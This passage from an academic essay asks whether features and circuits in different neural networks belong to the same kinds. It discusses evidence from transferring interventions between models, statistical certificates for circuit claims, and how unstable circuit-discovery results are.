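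In feature matching, two features match if their activity is similar enough, however the networks acquired them. Khalidi, by contrast, classifies memories partly by their history, and Krickel and Goddu classify capacities by how they develop. For networks, history may work better as evidence than as a criterion. Shi and colleagues propose that the training procedure and the objective determine which tests of similarity two separately trained models will reliably pass. They prove versions of this for two simple kinds of model, but some of their predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet the proofs' assumptions.

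Francken and colleagues choose the grain of a mechanism to suit a purpose. In feature matching, technical settings such as the number of dictionary entries or the maps researchers allow between networks often determine the grain. For example, the dictionary Ognev and colleagues trained has two entries for "United". We can't tell from a reconstruction score whether to count them as one feature or two.

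The choice of maps between representations can change a conclusion about convergence. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compared representations of the same astronomical objects as seen by two surveys with different depths and filters. It measured shared neighbours before and after fitting a linear map between the two sets. Agreement after fitting grew more with model size than agreement before fitting. Larger models could therefore hold more of the same information without arranging it in the same way.

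Williams and colleagues deny that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which is close to the pluralism of Francken and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its own learned structures. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activations layer by layer. Applied strictly, this standard would place two networks in different kinds if they go through the same steps in different numbers of layers. We would need a coarser description to place them in the same kind.

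### Predicting an intervention in another network

Interpretability researchers and philosophers of kinds can agree on a test of whether a category is projectible across networks. We learn a fact about a feature or circuit in one network, predict that the same fact holds for its counterpart in another, and check. The fact must be one we didn't use to find the counterpart. If we matched two features because they are active on the same words, we learn nothing new by checking that they are.

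Predicting the effect of an intervention is particularly useful. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) explains that a feature with a stronger observed association doesn't necessarily have a larger effect when someone intervenes on it. This limitation applies to every score calculated only from observed activations, including correlations.

Chen and colleagues ran such a test on two language models from one family, Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. They first trained a linear map, plus a constant, between the models' activations on ordinary text. Then they used 100 pairs of matching texts, one in English and one in another language, to find the direction that separated the two languages in one model. They mapped this direction into the other model and set its strength from that model's own activations. Finally, they changed the second model's activations along this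 direction while it answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a reply in the other language.

On average, the transferred directions made the model reply in the chosen language. This is a success for the weak version of universality, because the map was not trained to change the language of a reply. But the transferred direction worked about as well as one found in the receiving model itself for some languages, and hardly at all for others. So knowing that a direction controls the reply language in one Gemma model isn't enough to predict that its counterpart will do so in the other. Directions for following general formatting instructions also transferred less well.

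Chen and colleagues found a similar split among dictionary entries. They used another language model to change the topic of sentences while keeping their structure, for instance from buying fruit to fostering animals. Entries counted as structural if they were active on every version, and as semantic otherwise. The researchers then estimated each entry's contribution to the next word before and after transfer. Structural entries transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This suggests that "structural feature" may be a more projectible category than "semantic feature", but the measure is correlational and doesn't involve intervening on the entries.

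Some successful predictions are too easy to be good evidence. One entry in GPT-2 small helps to switch off an attention head by directing its attention to the marker at the start of the text. After transferring the entry to GPT-2 medium, Chen and colleagues found a head on which it had the same effect. But they had searched for such a head, and the entry also switched attention on in the larger model. A prediction that the entry will switch off some head is much easier to satisfy than a prediction about a head chosen beforehand.

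The shared dictionary is a harder test because its four models come from different families. Ognev and colleagues wrote descriptions of its entries and scored how well each description fitted the entry in each model. A description that was clear for one model was usually clear for the others, with a correlation of about 0.9. Faithfulness scores, which concern the entry's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. They also scored how closely each entry was tied to the model's input and to its output. The output scores correlated at 0.48 across pairs of models, so an entry's score in one model accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in another.

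Ognev and colleagues also give examples in which strengthening the same entry moved all four models towards the same concept. But entries that merely detected a particular token never had this effect. The researchers conclude that the models share a set of entries that can be used to intervene on them, but compute partly different things with those entries. By the test of prediction, findings about what activates an entry generalise across these models much better than findings about what the entry does.

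Circuits give a similar result. In the indirect-object experiment by He and colleagues, five models differed only in their seed. The success of the best pair of attention heads in one of them would have been a good guide to the other four, but a bad guide to GPT-2 small. On Boyle's account, this circuit could be a kind for models trained with one recipe without being a kind for all models of that design.

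### Whether interpretability needs a theory of kinds

Researchers who want to generalise beyond one network have good reason to want a theory of what makes parts of different networks the same. Sun and Toneva's plan to study small language models in place of large ones only works if the small model's parts belong to the same kinds as the large one's. A theory would also help when a prediction fails, because without one we can't tell whether the networks differ or we matched the wrong parts.

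How researchers talk about features also seems to call for a theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers posit both to explain what they can observe. Physicists expect to find the same particles in many objects. If features appeared in only one network, or in only one dictionary for that network, they would be less like particles and more like convenient summaries of measurements.

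However, monitoring or editing a single model doesn't require such a theory. If subtracting a dictionary entry reliably removes an unwanted behaviour, it doesn't matter whether another dictionary contains the entry. Even Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a faithful explanation refers to only one model and one range of data. A dictionary can also be useful across models without its entries being kinds. Chen and colleagues used a small Pythia model's dictionary as the starting point for training a larger model's dictionary, and needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to reach a high reconstruction score. That saving is useful even if many of the entries change their roles during training.

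I think this defence is right about tools for one model, though such tools still depend on some predictions. Someone editing a model who tests a dictionary entry on a thousand prompts expects it to have a similar effect on the next one. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* therefore proposes measuring how consistent an entry's effects are across contexts. The entry has to be projectible across inputs but doesn't need a counterpart in another network.

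That narrower kind of consistency isn't enough to support a claim that language models in general have a feature. A researcher who makes that claim has to say which models it covers and which effects should carry over. Chen and colleagues found that the directions that control the language of a reply tended to transfer better for more common languages, which may help in setting those limits. If that pattern held in other families of models, we could predict which directions would transfer.

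## What finite experiments can establish about sameness

Researchers can run only a limited number of interventions to test a prediction that a circuit in one network has a counterpart in another. He et al. calculate how many interventions it takes to settle a claim about a mechanism, and identify claims that no number of interventions could settle. They consider one network at a time, but their theory extends to claims that two networks are alike.

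### Information distance

The theory covers one-sided claims, such as "replacing these three attention heads transfers the answer more than 90 per cent of the time". An experimenter runs trials and may stop after any of them to assert the claim. The procedure is a certificate of level α if the probability of ever asserting a false claim is at most α, regardless of the true mechanism or how long the experiment lasts.

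To assert the claim safely, the experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. The hardest to rule out is the one whose results would look most like those of the true mechanism. The information distance, D*, is the rate at which evidence against this rival builds up. It is the average increase per trial in the natural logarithm of the odds against the rival when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way.

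He and colleagues prove that if D* is zero, no certificate can lead an experimenter to assert the claim with probability above α, even if the claim is true and the experiment never ends. If D* is positive, an experimenter who is certain to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. An adaptive experiment, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial, approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

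For a single set of heads, let p be its true success rate and t the threshold. The closest rival is a set that succeeds exactly at the threshold, and

D* = p log(p/t) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

If p is 0.95 and t is 0.90, each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90 and each failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.10. The average growth in the logarithm is

0.95 × 0.0541 − 0.05 × 0.6931 = 0.0167.

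For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is 3.00, so the experimenter needs at least 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 trials. If the set succeeds only 91 per cent of the time, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. For small gaps, halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials.

The number of interventions needed can therefore vary greatly between networks that do the task equally well. In simulated audits, it took a median of 391 interventions to certify that two heads suffice in one of the GPT-2 models, where the best pair succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time. It took 93,916 to certify that three heads suffice in the original GPT-2 small, where the best three succeed 90.5 per cent of the time.

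D* can also be zero for a true claim. It is zero for the parity network and its feed-forward twin if the experimenter sees only their inputs and outputs at the matching delay. Internal recordings don't always help either. Suppose an experimenter can record three units of a five-unit parity network in which every unit reads all the others. The two hidden units have signal strengths of 0.4 and 0.8 in one version of the network, and 0.5 and 0.64 in another. The recordings depend on the hidden units only through the product of these strengths, which is 0.32 in both versions, so from a known starting state, recordings of any length are equally probable for the two versions. If the experimenter sets one hidden unit to a chosen state even once, the two versions give different results.

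### One witness or every rival

The statement "this network's circuit has three heads" combines the claims that some set of at most three heads suffices and that no set of fewer than three does.

The claim that some set suffices is existential, so one example, or witness, establishes it. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how far the best witness is above the threshold. Other candidates add a little, because each is another chance for a useless set to pass by luck. He and colleagues deal with this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates in the order a search proposes them. Half goes to the first, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. For each candidate, they count only results obtained after the search proposes it. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on how early the search finds the witness, even if there are 10^26 possible sets.

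To show that no smaller set suffices, an experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. The minimum number of trials is the sum of the minimums for each set. Suppose there are only three smaller sets, which succeed 50, 80 and 89 per cent of the time, and the threshold is 90 per cent. Ruling them out takes at least 6, 67 and 5,549 trials respectively, so nearly all of the trials are needed for the set just below the threshold.

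Testing many sets doesn't make a false universal claim more likely to pass. If the claim is false, at least one set reaches the threshold, and the claim can pass only if the experimenter wrongly rules out that set. The chance of that is at most 5 per cent, however many other sets there are. Most sets also take few trials to rule out. A set that succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time has at most a 1 per cent chance of failing twice in a row, so two failures are enough.

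### The registered audits

He and colleagues tried this on seven language models trained to follow instructions, using the tasks about indirect objects, capitals and multiple-choice questions. A search proposed sets of heads for each model and task, and a pilot experiment estimated how often they succeeded. The researchers recorded the claims, candidate sets and predicted costs before running the audit on freshly drawn prompts, so they could not adjust a claim after seeing its result.

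The researchers audited 223 claims that some set of a given size suffices, and certified 220. Each certificate took between 32 and 45,329 interventions. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the certified claims. The researchers had designed the ranges to contain it 80 per cent of the time, so their predictions were slightly cautious.

At an error level of 5 per cent per claim, several of the 220 claims could be false. The researchers therefore tested each certified set again on a separate sample of prompts. Every set beat its threshold, though five did so narrowly enough to leave some doubt.

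All three failures occurred in the smallest model, at a threshold of 98 per cent. The sets tested most often had success rates between 98.04 and 98.10 per cent. If those were the true rates, the formula gives a minimum of about 730,000 interventions at 98.04 per cent and 115,000 at 98.10 per cent. Audits typically need about three times the minimum, so the budget of 200,000 was too small.

The researchers registered a claim only if the pilot suggested it was true, so the success rate of 220 out of 223 doesn't show that most claims about circuits are true. The claims also overlap. For each threshold, the researchers registered one claim for the smallest number of heads that seemed to work and another for one more head. If three heads suffice, it follows that at most four are needed. The audits are better evidence that researchers can predict how much work it will take to establish a claim.

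Ruling out smaller sets took more interventions. The researchers used about 2.3 million to certify all 118 of the universal claims they audited, compared with 335,000 for the 220 existential claims. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model meant testing between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. The two kinds of claim together determined the exact circuit size at the 90 per cent threshold in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

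### Estimates from a fixed batch

Researchers more often test a circuit on a fixed batch of prompts and compare the observed success rate with the threshold. He and colleagues simulated this test for claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimate supported the false claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

Sampling noise alone can explain an error rate this high. A set with a true success rate of 89.5 per cent will succeed on more than 90 of 100 prompts about 39 per cent of the time. Picking the best of several sets raises the error rate further if many of them are near the threshold. In a recurrent network with 42 candidate sets, running 100 trials of each led 59 per cent of the time to a claim that was false by half a percentage point.

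The certificates led to no false claims in 3,600 simulated audits of the GPT-2 models. In the hardest test, all 42 sets in a recurrent network had success rates exactly at the threshold, so any claim that one exceeded it was false. The procedure produced such a claim in 1.4 per cent of 50,000 audits, within the permitted 5 per cent.

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good also makes errors more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides error bounds that remain valid however often the experimenter checks. Using the paper's simplest formula, an experimenter who fixes the number of trials in advance needs about 18,400 to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. If the bounds must hold at every possible stopping point, the same number of trials gives an estimate only to within 2.5 points. In Asiaee's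 experiments, a method that accounts for how much the results vary reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

Asiaee also points out that a score depends on how the interventions are chosen. Swapping each variable with a probability of 0.1 is a much milder test than using a probability of 0.5. If researchers tested one network with the first probability and another with the second, the scores might differ only because of the choice of test.

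### The reliability of circuit scores

Enough trials can make a score precise, but the circuit behind it may still depend on arbitrary choices. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) created 100 new datasets for each task by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. They then reran the whole circuit search on the same language models with each dataset.

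The researchers compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, so two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. When they reworded the prompts instead, the average was 0.80, or about 89 shared connections out of 100.

Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In one Llama model with about a billion parameters, two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared only three connections, yet each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the inputs.

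Some of this variation comes from the network itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. They say unstable circuits are consistent with a network having several equally good explanations, but do not prove that it does, because better estimates might remove some of the instability.

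Researchers who compare two networks need to know how much the result varies across repeated searches of a single network. Suppose they match the heads of two networks of the same design, search for a circuit in each, and get a Jaccard index of 0.56 between the two circuits. They can't conclude that the networks differ if repeated searches of either network alone produce the same amount of overlap.

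Faithfulness scores can also be misleading. They measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers disable the other parts or replace their activations with ones from elsewhere. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to produce alternatives of equal size, then compared their scores with their behaviour on new inputs. Some alternatives scored higher than the known mechanism but reproduced much less of the model's behaviour on these inputs. This happened even when the replacement activations came from other real prompts.

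A circuit's error score can also change abruptly as the circuit grows. In one case in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), the score was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 when more were added, although adding connections should ideally bring a circuit closer to the full model. The paper attributes most poor scores to how the measure combines the effects of connections, rather than to a lack of important connections.

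*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible research choices and concludes that circuit evidence does not hold up when those choices change. It also cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the input statistics while keeping the task the same and found differently structured circuits that carried out the same computation.

The certificates avoid part of this problem because they use new prompts to test whatever set the search finds. But they establish only that some set of a given size suffices, and another search might find a different set that also suffices.

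### Equality within a tolerance

We can extend He and colleagues' theory to pairs of systems by treating two networks as one larger system and letting each trial intervene on either network. They don't make this extension themselves, so the conclusions and experimental requirements here are inferences from their theorem.

Suppose matching interventions succeed exactly 95 per cent of the time in both networks. No finite experiment can certify that the rates are equal, because it cannot rule out every small difference, such as 95 versus 95.0001 per cent. Unequal rates can be arbitrarily close to the true pair, so D* is zero. An experiment can, however, certify that the rates differ by less than a stated amount.

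| Claim about the two success rates | True rates | Minimum average trials, both networks together |
|---|---|---|
| They are equal | 95% and 95% | no number is enough |
| They differ by less than 1 point | 95% and 95% | 11,400 |
| They differ by less than 5 points | 95% and 95% | 500 |
| They are different | 95% and 90% | 650 |

An experiment can thus certify a difference even when it can't certify exact equality. Certifying approximate equality also requires a tolerance wider than the true difference. If the true rates differ by one point, no experiment can certify that they differ by less than one.

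The same reasoning applies to how often two networks agree. If they respond alike to every possible matching intervention, about 300 trials without a disagreement are enough to certify that they agree more than 99 per cent of the time. When there are too many possible trials to check them all, no sample can certify that the networks always agree, since they might differ on one trial in a billion. For lists of three numbers, an experimenter could check all 27.

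Counts are different because they change in whole steps. An experiment can certify that two networks both have a circuit size of three if, in each network, the best set of three is above the threshold and every smaller set is below it. For the smallest and largest of the Qwen2.5 models that recalled capitals, He and colleagues needed three certificates per model: some set of three heads suffices, no single head does, and no pair does. The claim that the two circuit sizes are equal therefore depends on six certificates. If each has a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30 per cent. Reducing that to 5 per cent would require a lower chance of error for each certificate and raise the minimum amount of testing by about 60 per cent.

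Two systems with almost identical mechanisms can have very different scores, so they could fail a test that allows only a small difference in score. For example, a parity network whose four units are equally reliable, at about 0.82, has 1.13 bits of integrated information. If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable, the value drops to 0.33 bits. In this case, it would make more sense to set the tolerance on the units' reliabilities.

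The claim that two networks run the same algorithm also has an existential version, that a stated algorithm fits both within a tolerance, and a universal version, that no other algorithm fits. Researchers can establish the existential version by finding one good alignment map for each network among the maps they allow. The universal version requires them to rule out every alternative, which they can do for a finite list of candidates and a fixed collection of maps, but not for algorithms that nobody has listed.

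### What each kind of evidence can exclude

Testing predictions on new cases can rule out explanations that fit only the original ones, but researchers have to allow for noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds circuits for different versions of a task and tests each circuit on the other versions. Resampling alone could change the estimate of a circuit's faithfulness by a median of 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller drop would not usually count as a failure to transfer. The paper treats two circuits as evidence of distinct mechanisms only if neither works for the other's version of the task. If one does, it may contain the parts that the other version needs.

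A match between two systems is evidence against a rival explanation only if the match would be unlikely under that explanation. For each kind of evidence, the table therefore gives an example of a rival explanation that the evidence can rule out and one that it cannot.

| Evidence that two systems match | A rival it can exclude | A rival it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both are accurate on lists that include permutations | A program that always answers "no" | A system that ticks boxes where the other sorts |
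| Both make the same mistakes, beyond what the difficulty of the items explains | An equally accurate system that fails on different items | A different mechanism with the same weakness |
| Recordings of their internal states match | A feed-forward chain with the same outputs as a recurrent network | A network whose unrecorded units differ but have the same combined effect |
| Matching interventions have the same effects, with the permitted alignment maps fixed beforehand | A network that holds the same information but doesn't use it | Another algorithm that predicts the same effects for the interventions tried |
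| Predictions from one system hold in the other, on inputs that nobody used to match their parts | An alignment map that fits only the original inputs | A mechanism that differs only outside the range of the predictions |
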